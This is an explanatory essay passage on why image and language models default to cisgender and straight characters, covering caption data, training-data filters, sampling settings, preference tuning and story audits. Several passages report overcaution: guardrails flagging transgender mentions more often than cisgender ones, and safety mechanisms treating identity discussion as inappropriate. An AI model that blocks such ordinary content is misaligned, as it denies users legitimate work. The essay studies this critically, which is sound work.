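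Image generators are one of Dong and Wang's case studies, and sorting faces by gender is unusually easy to defend there. A generated portrait depicts nobody real, so a wrong label can't misgender anyone or override anyone's account of themselves. Dong and Wang therefore consider it less illegitimate than sorting real people, but not harmless, because it still reinforces the idea that gender is visible. It is also more valid as measurement, since a generated person has a perceived gender but no gender identity that the label could get wrong. Counting faces can therefore show whether most of a model's managers look like men, but not how many of them are cisgender.

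The legitimacy argument requires accepting that people have the final say over their own gender. Dong and Wang openly adopt this as a commitment, but many people reject it. The validity argument doesn't require it, because even someone who believes that sex at birth determines gender has to admit that a generated face has no birth record.

### What audits of generated faces can detect

An audit that sorts faces into "man" and "woman" therefore can't show whether a model has a cisgender default. One image model might produce 100 pictures resembling photographs of cisgender women, while another produces 50 like those and 50 resembling photographs of trans women. At the error rates Scheuerman and colleagues found, software would count about 98 women from the first model and 93 from the second, and an auditor would conclude that the second had produced a few more men.

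Most research on gender in image models has this limitation. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on bias, 32 of which dealt with gender. Only six went beyond men and women. Wan and colleagues also note that "gender" in these papers refers to perceived presentation and roles, not identity.

One of the largest audits shows how little can be learned about trans and non-binary people from the numbers. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender, and kept about 2.29 million images. They labelled the people in them using InternVL2-8B, a model that can interpret images. It matched human labels on 228 of 229 test images. But the humans had also judged by looking, so the test shows only that the software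 and people read appearances alike, and doesn't establish that either can identify anyone's gender.

Girrbach and colleagues then repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as an extra option. The software applied it to 332 of about 5.7 million detected figures, or roughly one in 17,000. This rate can't be compared directly with the Canadian census, in which about one person in 700 is non-binary, because the census records what people say about themselves, while the audit records labels that a program assigned by appearance. The low count could reflect the image models, the labelling program or the fact that non-binary people have no single look. Girrbach and colleagues consider 332 too few to analyse and acknowledge that gender can't necessarily be perceived from an image.

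Sorting pictures by eye doesn't reveal the gender identity of the people in them. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently sorted pictures into male, female and unknown. They agreed closely, which they attribute mainly to how stereotypical the pictures were. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), an audit of six models' pictures of hospital staff, found no androgynous figures. Both results suggest that these models produce a narrow range of gender presentation, but neither shows that the people pictured are cisgender. Such a narrow range would leave out people who look androgynous, whether they are trans, non-binary or cisgender.

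The rules for sorting pictures can also hide non-binary people. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) gave annotators an "Others" category for cases such as non-binary people. But when two annotators couldn't agree on someone's gender, the study classified the picture as low quality, the same category it used for blurred faces.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) acknowledges in a footnote that its analysis excludes non-binary people, but adds that inferring non-binary gender from appearance would risk misrepresenting them.

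Labelling software may also have defaults. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models on pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, including firefighters and nurses. A human checked that none had visible gender markers. As the title indicates, the models tended to suppress female representations when the evidence was ambiguous. Auditors who force such software to choose a gender could therefore mistake its default for the image model's. Girrbach and colleagues, who used an earlier version of one of these models, reduced this risk by cropping out each person's surroundings and allowing the answer "unclear".

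### Measurements that don't require guessing

The simplest alternative is to count explicit statements of gender identity in a text. For research on real people, Keyes recommends using the gender they disclose themselves. An invented character can't disclose anything independently of the text, but researchers can count how often characters are described as trans. They still have to allow for characters whose gender identity is never mentioned.

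Researchers can study image models by comparing prompts that differ by only a word. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared gender-neutral prompts with masculine and feminine ones, and found that the neutral versions were closer to the masculine at every internal stage of producing the picture. A similar test could compare "a woman" with "a transgender woman", using "a cisgender woman" as the control and the same starting noise for all three. If the pictures for "a woman" matched only the control, that would be evidence of a cisgender default, and nobody would have to decide whether any face belonged to a trans person.

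Researchers could also count specific features. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) measures how depicted people's attributes change with the gender word in the prompt. Scheuerman and colleagues likewise prefer labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" to labeling gender. Dong and Wang caution that a researcher who treats long hair as a substitute for femininity is still predicting gender.

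Comparing prompts shows what a model associates with a word, but not whether the association is fair. A large difference between the outputs for "a woman" and "a transgender woman" might mean that the model has learned a caricature. If there is no difference, the model may have ignored the word "transgender".

People from the groups depicted are better placed to judge the pictures. Trans women can say whether pictures of "a transgender woman" resemble anyone they know, and Ungless and colleagues surveyed non-cisgender people for a similar purpose. But they can't tell the gender identity of an unlabelled face either. Researchers could test how much of the cisgender default comes from viewers by showing a wide range of people unlabelled portraits from several models and asking what they assume about each person's gender identity. If nearly everyone answered "cisgender" for every picture, the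 assumption would come mostly from the viewers. Substantial differences between models would mean that the pictures contribute too.

### Trans people who want to be recognised

The claim that gender identity is invisible can be overstated, because some trans and non-binary people present themselves in recognisable ways and want others to notice. The Instagram photographs that Scheuerman and colleagues studied included an agender person in a T-shirt reading "not cis", a bearded trans man holding up a syringe, presumably for testosterone, and a shirtless trans man with scars from chest surgery. Many human viewers would understand at least the T-shirt. Three of the services classified its wearer as male and the fourth as female.

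An image model could include such details without suggesting that all trans people display them, just as viewers infer from a wedding ring that someone is probably married but don't conclude that people without rings are single. Making a trans person recognisable requires a sign, but the sign need not be a stereotype. It becomes one if the model uses it every time, or if it is a supposed physical flaw rather than something a person might choose to show.

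Signs of this kind work less well for non-binary people, whose appearance may not indicate their identity. One genderqueer user in the study wrote in a caption, in capital letters, that people should not call them "girl" or "she". Their face did not show this, and every service that classified gender labelled them female.

Many people state their gender identity themselves. When Scheuerman and colleagues collected their data, Instagram had about 7.8 million posts tagged #transgender and 98,000 tagged #cisgender, although cisgender people vastly outnumber trans people. Trans users who want others to know they are trans can say so in words beside an ordinary portrait.

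A generative model can also state a person's gender identity wherever it produces text. "Maya, a trans woman, chaired the meeting" specifies Maya's gender identity, which a picture of her might not show, without describing her body. The argument that gender identity is invisible is therefore a much better defence of a model that produces only portraits than of one that writes stories.

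## How training data and sampling produce the default

People who caption photographs seldom use explicit terms such as "a trans woman". Someone who posts a picture of a colleague giving a talk will probably write "Maya presenting in Leeds" whether Maya is trans or cisgender. An image model cannot learn from that caption to associate the picture with the word "transgender". Developers then filter the data, train the model, often tune it on human preferences, and choose how to sample its output. Some of these steps roughly copy the imbalance in the data, while others could make it many times larger.

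### An invented collection of captions

Suppose a developer collects 1,000,000 captioned photographs, each showing one person. Trans people appear in 10,000 of them, and 2,000 of those have captions that mention the person is trans. All the details in this example are invented.

| Scene | Photographs of trans people | Caption mentions it | Caption doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest or Pride march | 800 | 700 | 100 |
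| Medicine | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| Pornography | 600 | 550 | 50 |
| Everything else | 8,200 | 400 | 7,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

A model learns what to produce for "a person" mainly from the 998,000 photographs whose captions don't mention trans status. Trans people appear in 8,000 of these, or 0.8%. If the model matched these proportions exactly, 0.8% of the people it produced would resemble the trans people in the photographs, and viewers would take nearly all of that 0.8% to be cisgender.

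The model learns the word "transgender" from the other 2,000 photographs. Protests, medicine and pornography account for 80% of these, but only 18% of all the photographs of trans people. A model that copied this distribution perfectly would show one of those scenes four times out of five when prompted with the word. This can happen without any hostility from caption writers, if they mention that someone is trans only when it seems relevant. That habit leaves trans people unidentified in ordinary photographs, which contributes to the default, and attaches the word "transgender" to unusual ones, which contributes to the stereotype.

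Most of the default comes from the base rate, since perfect captions would raise the share only from 0.8% to 1%. Caption writers' choices have a larger effect on people who are recognisably trans. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 photographs contain a visible sign, such as a badge or a flag, and captions mention trans status in 1,200 of those. Recognisably trans people then appear in about 1 in 670 photographs in the whole collection, but in only about 1 in 3,300 of the photographs behind "a person".

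"Cisgender" is even rarer in captions, although it accurately describes the people in 990,000 of the photographs. A model therefore learns the word from a few unusual pictures, such as diagrams in articles about gender, rather than from ordinary photographs of cisgender people. Models also split the word into fragments, and both problems are reasons to be cautious about the "cisgender" prompts that Ungless and colleagues used for comparison.

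### Evidence from real captions and text

Real captions show a similar pattern for women and men. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* examined pictures of 62 occupations in LAION, the public collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Captions specified gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics. In general, the more women there were in an occupation's pictures, the less often the captions used words for women (a correlation of −0.46).

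Researchers can't repeat this count for trans people by looking at the pictures, so they can only infer that caption writers mention trans status selectively, although the inference is strong.

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) found over 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia, 4.8 million of "she" and about 4,500 of "xe", most of which referred to an organisation called Xe. The paper also examined GloVe, an older method that represents each word using the words that appear near it. The words closest to "xe" were fragments such as "gtx" and "tl". "Transwoman" had meaningful neighbours, but they included "unkind" and "arrogant", while those of "woman" included "good" and "loving". A model can therefore fail to learn a word because it has too few examples, or learn hostile associations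 for a word that has enough.

### Whether models copy their data or exaggerate it

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* tested whether Stable Diffusion worsens the gender imbalance in its training data. The researchers wrote four prompts per occupation that left gender out, generated 500 pictures from each, and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. On average, the generated pictures were 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones.

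Most of the difference between the training data and the output arose because many training captions specified gender and the prompts didn't. Among engineers, for example, women made up 40% of the images whose captions specified gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The output was also 10% women. Across all occupations, the average difference fell to 4.4 percentage points when the researchers used only captions that omitted gender and were worded like the prompts. It was minimal when they used the training captions as prompts.

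Images generated from a prompt such as "a person" should likewise be compared with photographs whose captions don't mention gender identity. In the invented collection, trans people make up 0.8% of those photographs, and recognisably trans people far less. A model could produce almost nobody recognisably trans without exaggerating the pattern in its training data, because its developer trained it on captions that lead to that result.

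The study's measure of exaggeration would work poorly for trans people, however. The measure is |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|, where *G* and *T* are a group's percentages in the generated and training pictures. If a group made up 1% of the training pictures and disappeared from the output, the measure would show a change of only one percentage point. Dividing the generated share by the training share would give zero, which describes the group's disappearance much better.

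### Filters on web text

Developers remove much of the text they collect because it looks obscene, hateful or badly written. C4, a large web-text dataset from Google researchers, excludes any page containing a word from a blocklist originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

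Dodge and colleagues found that terms for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with exclusion than the other identity terms they tracked. In a sample of the excluded pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The list mostly excluded pages it was meant to exclude, but also many others. The researchers also searched for trans and non-binary terms but drew no separate conclusion about them.

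The blocklist includes the word "sex", so it would exclude any page that defines "transgender" or "cisgender" by referring to the sex recorded at birth, while keeping abusive pages that contain none of the listed words.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) directly measured how filtering affects trans people. They ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which developers built C4 and many later collections.

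| Filter | What it looks for | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | Sexual vocabulary | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | Slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | Toxic language | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Abusive language | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Of the four filters, only the C4 blocklist flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Its percentages are high because of how the researchers chose the sentences. They say that at least one filter had flagged each sentence, but the cisgender column adds up to only 77%, so some sentences must have passed all four. The table is useful for comparing the two groups, but it doesn't show that C4 lost three-quarters of its text about trans people.

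An earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), found that the same blocklist removed 2.3% of sentences naming Western men and 4.2% of those naming Western women. The study had no category for trans people. But even if a filter removed 10% of the text about trans people and 2% of everything else, text about trans people that started as 1% of the data would still make up about 0.92%. A blocklist like this can change which texts about trans people remain, but it can't by itself explain why trans people are absent from a model's stories.

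"Quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, remove far more. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed 45% of the sentences about Western men and 33% of those about Western women, so filters do not all work against the same groups.

It is also hard to say which filters shaped today's models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones seldom describe their filtering methods in enough detail to reproduce them. They found no mention of a filter for harmful content in several reports, including those for DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral.

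### Filters on images

Developers often filter image collections with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. The makers of LAION and of a newer collection, DataComp, discarded low-scoring image-caption pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw data and kept the top 30%. The filter removed captions containing words such as "transgender", "gay" and "lesbian" at much higher rates than captions with other identity words.

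The filter also increased the imbalance between men and women. In a sample of 11,000 single-face pictures, those that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% afterwards.

Hong and colleagues point out that captions with the identity words could come disproportionately from websites that describe their pictures badly, so the filter may not be reacting to the words themselves. But OpenAI didn't train CLIP to detect offensive content, so the pattern isn't simply another case of a blocklist catching sexual vocabulary.

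A CLIP filter might also strengthen the stereotype, though Hong and colleagues didn't test this. A photograph of a woman at her desk, captioned "transgender accountant", may get a low score because nothing in the picture matches "transgender", while a similar photograph with a trans pride flag on the desk may get a high one. The filter would then discard some of the few ordinary photographs that could have taught the model what transgender people usually look like.

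Filtering training data can change a model's default. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) compares two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, trained with identical settings. One was trained on the full data and the other on the same data with violent and sexual images removed. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

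OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" became 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its filters may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* raises the possibility of filter bias again for that later model.

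OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving extra weight to the kinds of pictures that filtering had made scarcer. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. A picture rated 80% likely to come from the unfiltered data counted four times in training (0.8 ÷ 0.2). With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values.

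OpenAI reports no results for trans people, and the method might help them less. Extra weight can't restore a kind of picture that a filter has removed entirely. OpenAI also made the classifier coarse so that it would track broad categories, and it could easily fail to distinguish a group that appears in 1% of pictures.

Companies also use filters after training, including guardrails, which are separate models that check prompts and answers while a product is in use. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, and all of them flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of transgender mentions and 22% of cisgender ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. Two human annotators would have kept 91% of the guardrail-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. If a product blocks whatever its guardrail flags, its users will see fewer trans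 characters than the underlying model writes.

### How temperature affects rare choices

Based on the figures above, captions and text filters reduce a 1% share by a fraction of its size, while the method used to sample words from a language model could reduce it a hundredfold.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares them, so if one token has a 1% chance and the only alternative has 99%, the less likely token's chance falls to 0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 1 in 10,000.

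Real stories rarely offer such a simple choice. After the words "She was a", the model chooses between "transgender", "retired", "tired", "brilliant" and many others, and the effect is much weaker when no single alternative dominates:

| Temperature | 1% option against one alternative at 99% | 1% option against 33 alternatives at 3% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 710 | 1 in 160 |
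| 0.5 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 300 |

A story can also introduce a trans character in several ways, such as through a remark about an old school photograph, and each involves a series of word choices. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore an illustration of how the setting works, not a prediction of what any chatbot will write.

Many programs also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen combined probability, such as 95%. At that setting, a token with a 99% chance would be the only one kept. The mathematics of both methods is certain, but their effect on trans characters depends on a product's settings and on the probabilities its model starts with, which have to be measured.

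### How guidance sharpens pictures

Stable Diffusion and many other image models use *classifier-free guidance* to make pictures fit their prompts more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then enlarges the difference between the two estimates:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

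If *w* is 1, the result is the estimate made with the prompt. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models Ungless and colleagues tested, is 7.5.

Under idealised assumptions, a program using guidance generates a picture *x* for a prompt *c* with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) × *p*(*c*|*x*)^*w*, where *p*(*x*) is how common such a picture is in general and *p*(*c*|*x*) is how likely it is to have the prompt as its caption. Suppose two pictures are equally common and identical except that the person in one has long hair, which makes the caption "a woman" twice as likely. Without guidance, the program would generate the long-haired version twice as often as the other. At *w* = 7.5, it would do so 2^7.5, or about 181, times as often.

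For the prompt "a woman", guidance should favour people whose appearance fits the word most obviously. It would make androgynous women, trans or cisgender, less common in the images, but not trans women who look like most other women, because the caption "a woman" is just as likely for them. Guidance narrows the range of gender presentation, and it affects the share of trans people only to the extent that they look different from cisgender people.

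When the prompt is "a transgender woman", guidance is likely to favour whatever distinguishes photographs with that caption from photographs in general. If caption writers mention trans status mostly in photographs of protests, guidance would strongly favour flags and placards. The generated images could then be more stereotyped than the training data.

The idealised reading is not exactly true, because it describes finished pictures, while the program applies guidance to noisy ones. Doing this at every stage doesn't produce the distribution in the formula. Guidance also enlarges any errors in the two noise estimates, which is one reason high settings can produce garish colours.

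The formula can also give wrong results when applied to groups of people. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, women made up 10% of the engineers both in training pictures whose captions left gender out and in generated pictures, presumably made at or near the usual guidance setting. If men and women are equally common in the training pictures as a whole, a picture of a man is nine times as likely to have the caption "engineer". Raising nine to the power of 7.5 would wrongly predict about 14 million male engineers for each woman.

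A likely explanation is that "engineer" fits anyone in a hard hat holding technical drawings, so gender hardly affects how well the whole picture matches the caption. The 181-fold preference applies to pictures that are identical in every other way, so it doesn't mean that a group's share of the output will change 181-fold.

### What preference tuning changes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to make it useful as a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In preference tuning, people choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of preference tuning.

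*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 models, made by putting four Llama and Pythia models through different combinations of these stages. The study used 90,000 prompts that stated a named person's gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid", and had software judge whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this happened for trans, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

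| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO widened the gap in three of the four models. DPO alone clearly narrowed it in the two Pythia models, but the drop in Llama 7B was well within the margin of error. In Llama 13B, most of the increase appeared after fine-tuning, before DPO. These results don't show that preference tuning always makes models more negative about trans people, and the earlier fine-tuning may matter more.

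For one prompt, the opening of a sentence about an "out and proud bigender person", Llama 13B's chance of producing a negative continuation rose from 5% to over 90% after DPO. The untuned model wrote about a slow but important transition. After DPO, it wrote that the person was living a lie and feared being fired.

The tuning data may be partly responsible. Ovalle and colleagues searched three preference datasets for words such as "transgender" and found 1,043 examples in one drawn from Reddit, 250 in another and 12 in the third. The Reddit examples included arguments about trans athletes. As with captions, people had mostly used these words when being trans was the subject. The researchers didn't separate the effect of these examples from the effect of bias already in the models.

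They also tested which statements DPO had made relatively more likely, using 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences, with one sentence in each pair about a trans or non-binary group and the other about a binary one. A model with no preference would favour each about half the time. The tuned models favoured the sentence about the trans or non-binary group in 51% to 92% of pairs. On this test, fine-tuning before DPO gave better results than DPO alone in three of the four models, the opposite of what the continuations suggested.

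Developers could easily miss such changes. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 leading chatbot models and found that the bias tests concentrated on men and women. But their own experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so large current chatbots may behave differently.

Ovalle and colleagues' prompts all stated a gender identity, so the results don't show how tuning affects a story about "a woman". The effect could be large in theory, because DPO's mathematical target multiplies the odds of one answer over another by the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power of 1/β. β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Their models used a β of 0.1, so the power is 10.

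Suppose an untuned model makes 1 woman in 100 trans, and people choose the story with the cisgender woman 55% of the time when everything else is equal. The odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and 1.22 to the power of 10 is about 7.4. Tuning would then reduce the share of women who are trans to about 1 in 740. If people preferred the story with the trans woman by the same margin, the share would rise to about 1 in 14.

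Real training seldom reaches this target, and people may have no consistent preference when everything else is equal. Researchers could easily test the direction of the effect with an open model. They could give its untuned and tuned versions the same few thousand story openings about a woman, sample at a temperature of 1, and count the trans characters in each version's output.

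## What models produce when the prompt leaves gender identity out

The most direct test of a cisgender default would be to give a model thousands of unmarked prompts and count the trans characters in its answers. Two studies of chatbot stories from 2023 come close to this, and both found almost no trans characters. The image studies can't count trans people, so they measure related things, such as how many people in the pictures look like women.

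### Couples and workplaces in 2023

Between 29 March and 14 April 2023, Gillespie gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. One prompt asked for a three-paragraph love story with a happy ending. Another asked for a story about two people who want to marry against their parents' wishes. Neither mentioned anyone's gender. He and his assistants coded a couple as straight if one partner had masculine pronouns and the other had feminine ones. If pronouns were missing but the story otherwise followed the same pattern, they coded the couple as "presumably straight".

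| Couple | Love story | Parents object to the marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 177 | 125 |
| Presumably straight | 20 | 46 |
| Impossible to tell | 0 | 28 |
| Clearly queer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 198 | 200 |

Both queer couples came from Bard. In the wedding story, the parents object because the partners are the same sex. It is the only one of the 200 stories in which parents object to sexuality.

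These counts concern sexuality. None of the 198 love stories identifies a character as trans, but that is weak evidence because the stories have only 396 main characters.

The only trans character he reports appeared in response to a third prompt, about someone who faces discrimination at work and then goes home to cook a favourite meal. Of the 200 stories, 133 involved gender discrimination, 81 race and 20 ethnicity, with some counted more than once. Age and religion came up three times each, and transphobia once. No story was about sexual orientation, disability or pregnancy. The main character was female in 195 of the stories.

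One trans character in 200 stories is 0.5%, which gives a representation ratio of 0.63 against a base rate of 0.8% and 0.21 against 2.34%. Neither ratio means much, because the 95% confidence interval around one in 200 runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which includes every national estimate given earlier. Gillespie accepts that a single story may be reasonable numerically, but he uses public debate as his benchmark and finds one story out of proportion to the attention that discrimination against trans people receives. A third possible benchmark is trans people's share of actual discrimination cases, which is probably higher than their share of the population.

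Gillespie doesn't present his counts as statistical measures, and he calls the exercise an "algorithmic poke" rather than a full audit. He had to sign in to each tool, so his location or earlier prompts may have affected the answers. Bing also sometimes searched the web and used the results in its stories.

### Half a million short stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) used a much larger sample in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. They wrote 50 scenarios about American students, workers, couples, friends and siblings, each in two versions. The neutral version might ask for a story about a student who excels in science class. The other version added someone in a weaker position, such as a struggling student mentored by a star student. Between August and November 2023, they ran each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times on each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2), asking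 for no more than 100 words each time.

To analyze 500,000 stories, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 to extract each character's name and the gendered words that referred to them. They classified characters referred to with words like "she", "Mrs" or "sister" as feminine, "he" or "husband" as masculine, and "they" or "Mx" as non-binary. Before this training, the model often confused singular "they" with plural "they". Afterwards, 98% of the gender references it extracted were correct, and it found 97% of the gender references in the test stories.

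In the neutral stories, characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% of the total. The exception was ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in stories about students. The median representation ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10.

The denominator of that ratio comes from a 2021 Census Bureau survey, in which 50.5% of respondents described themselves as female, 47.2% as male and 1.7% as "none of these". Shieh and colleagues treated the last group as non-binary. They left out a fourth answer, "transgender", and rescaled the other three:

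1.7 ÷ (1.7 + 50.5 + 47.2) = 1.7%

A ratio of 0.10 means that about 0.17% of characters, or one in 590, had non-binary pronouns. The exception, ChatGPT 3.5's 3.9%, gives a ratio of 2.3, so by this measure the model over-represented non-binary students.

The 1.7% figure for non-binary people is probably too high. Pew Research Center's figure for transgender and non-binary adults combined is 1.6%, and the Canadian census figure for non-binary people is 0.14%. Measured against the Canadian figure, non-binary people would be slightly over-represented in the same stories, with a ratio of 1.2. Shares are generally higher in American surveys than in the Canadian census, so the models probably did under-represent non-binary people, but not necessarily tenfold.

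Pronouns are also an imperfect guide to identity. Some non-binary people use "she" or "he", and a story may call a student "they" because it never specifies the student's gender. The program's 98% accuracy is an average over all gender references, nearly all of them binary. The share being measured is one in 590, so mislabeling one reference in every 500 could account for that entire share or hide a real share of that size.

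### Why the trans characters are missing from the count

Pronouns are even less useful for telling whether a character is trans, because most trans women use "she" and most trans men use "he". Shieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify trans characters, and they give no representation ratio for this group. Their word list counts "transwoman" as feminine and "transman" as masculine.

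They searched all 500,000 stories for particular identity words. "Gay" described someone in nine stories and "transgender" in three. "Lesbian", "bisexual", "transwoman" and "transman" appeared in none. The published list doesn't include "non-binary", "trans" on its own or the more usual two-word spelling "trans woman". A word search would also miss stories that describe a character's transition without using any of these terms.

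Even so, three is very few among about 612,000 named characters. If 0.8% of them were trans, there would be about 4,900 trans characters, and only about one in 1,600 of those would be identifiable as trans. If one in 100 were identifiable, the search should have found about 49. Chance could explain why Gillespie's love stories had no identifiable trans characters, but it can't explain a count this low among so many characters.

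The study is good evidence that these five models almost never described a character as transgender unless the prompt asked for it. It is weaker evidence that they wrote all the other characters as cisgender, because the stories rarely indicate whether a character is cisgender or transgender.

All three stories with the word "transgender" are about someone who becomes homeless after coming out. Counting Gillespie's workplace story, models introduced four trans characters without being asked, all in stories about being mistreated for being trans. Four is a small number, and Gillespie's prompt had already specified discrimination. But the pattern resembles that of photograph captions, where writers tend to mention that someone is trans only when it seems relevant.

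Adding characters in weaker positions brought in slightly more gay and trans people. Of the 12 stories that mention either, ten put the gay or trans person in the weaker role, none put them in the stronger role, and two came from neutral prompts. Llama 2 also produced 32 stories about a non-binary character called Alex and a romantic partner, one of whom supported the other financially. Alex was the dependent one in all 32. In comparable stories about straight couples, the man supported the woman 66% of the time. The Alex result covers one name in one model, so it may not apply to non-binary characters in general.

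Shieh and colleagues used the same census survey to estimate that 5.6% of couples are something other than a man and a woman. At that rate, Gillespie's 198 love stories should have included about 11 such couples, but he found one, far too few to be explained by chance. Fewer than 3% of Shieh and colleagues' own couples were not straight, with ratios from 0.28 for two women down to 0.04 for two non-binary partners. The evidence for a straight default in 2023 is stronger than for a cisgender one, mainly because pronouns usually reveal whether a couple is straight.

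### What people would have written

Neither Gillespie nor Shieh and colleagues compared the chatbots' stories with stories by people, so it's hard to say what the three "transgender" stories mean. A person asked for 100 words about an American dentist might never mention that anyone is trans either. If people also mentioned it in only three of 500,000 stories, the models would only be reflecting how people write very short fiction. If people mentioned it in 300, the models would be leaving out 99% of the trans characters that human writers include.

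*Marked Personas* (2023) gave people and models the same prompts, which asked for descriptions of members of particular groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes in their descriptions than people did. Because the prompts named the groups, the study doesn't show whom people write about when a prompt leaves identity open, but the same design would work for prompts of that kind.

The human sample would have to be fairly large. If human writers identify a character as trans in one story per 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 stories for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Using collections of very short fiction published before chatbots became common would be cheaper than commissioning new stories, though their authors were answering different prompts.

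People who think a model should write as people do would accept human stories as the benchmark. But Gillespie objects that published stories have left minorities out for decades, so he would see a perfect match with existing fiction as confirmation of the problem.

### Later studies of stories

The models in both studies are now several generations old. Newer studies confirm that strong defaults persist in stories, but these studies are mostly about men and women or about couples. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in AI-written stories about animals, reviews earlier research on AI-written fiction. The gender findings it describes compare female characters with male ones.

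*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examined the largest recent collection, about 150,000 children's stories from five models in the OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1 families, but it also counted only "he" and "she". It found more gender bias when the prompt was neutral than when it included a stereotypical trait, whichever gender the trait was associated with. At least for men and women, the default was stronger when the prompt left details out.

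*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to repeating Gillespie's study of love stories. In its stories about a nurse's romance, the nurse is almost always a woman named Sarah who falls for a man named Marcus. When the word "his" was added to the prompt to make the nurse male, some stories featured same-sex couples, but most gave him a female partner. The straight default that Gillespie found in 2023 evidently persisted in these newer stories. They don't mention whether Sarah is trans, so they provide no evidence on that point.

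The 2023 results for trans characters may no longer hold, even though the straight default does. Developers change their models' defaults and sometimes overcorrect. *Neutrality Bites* describes a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some male-dominated occupations, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias. Safety measures could also have the opposite effect. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund generated stories in Swedish and English and found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default, and that safety mechanisms might treat any discussion of identity as "inappropriate".

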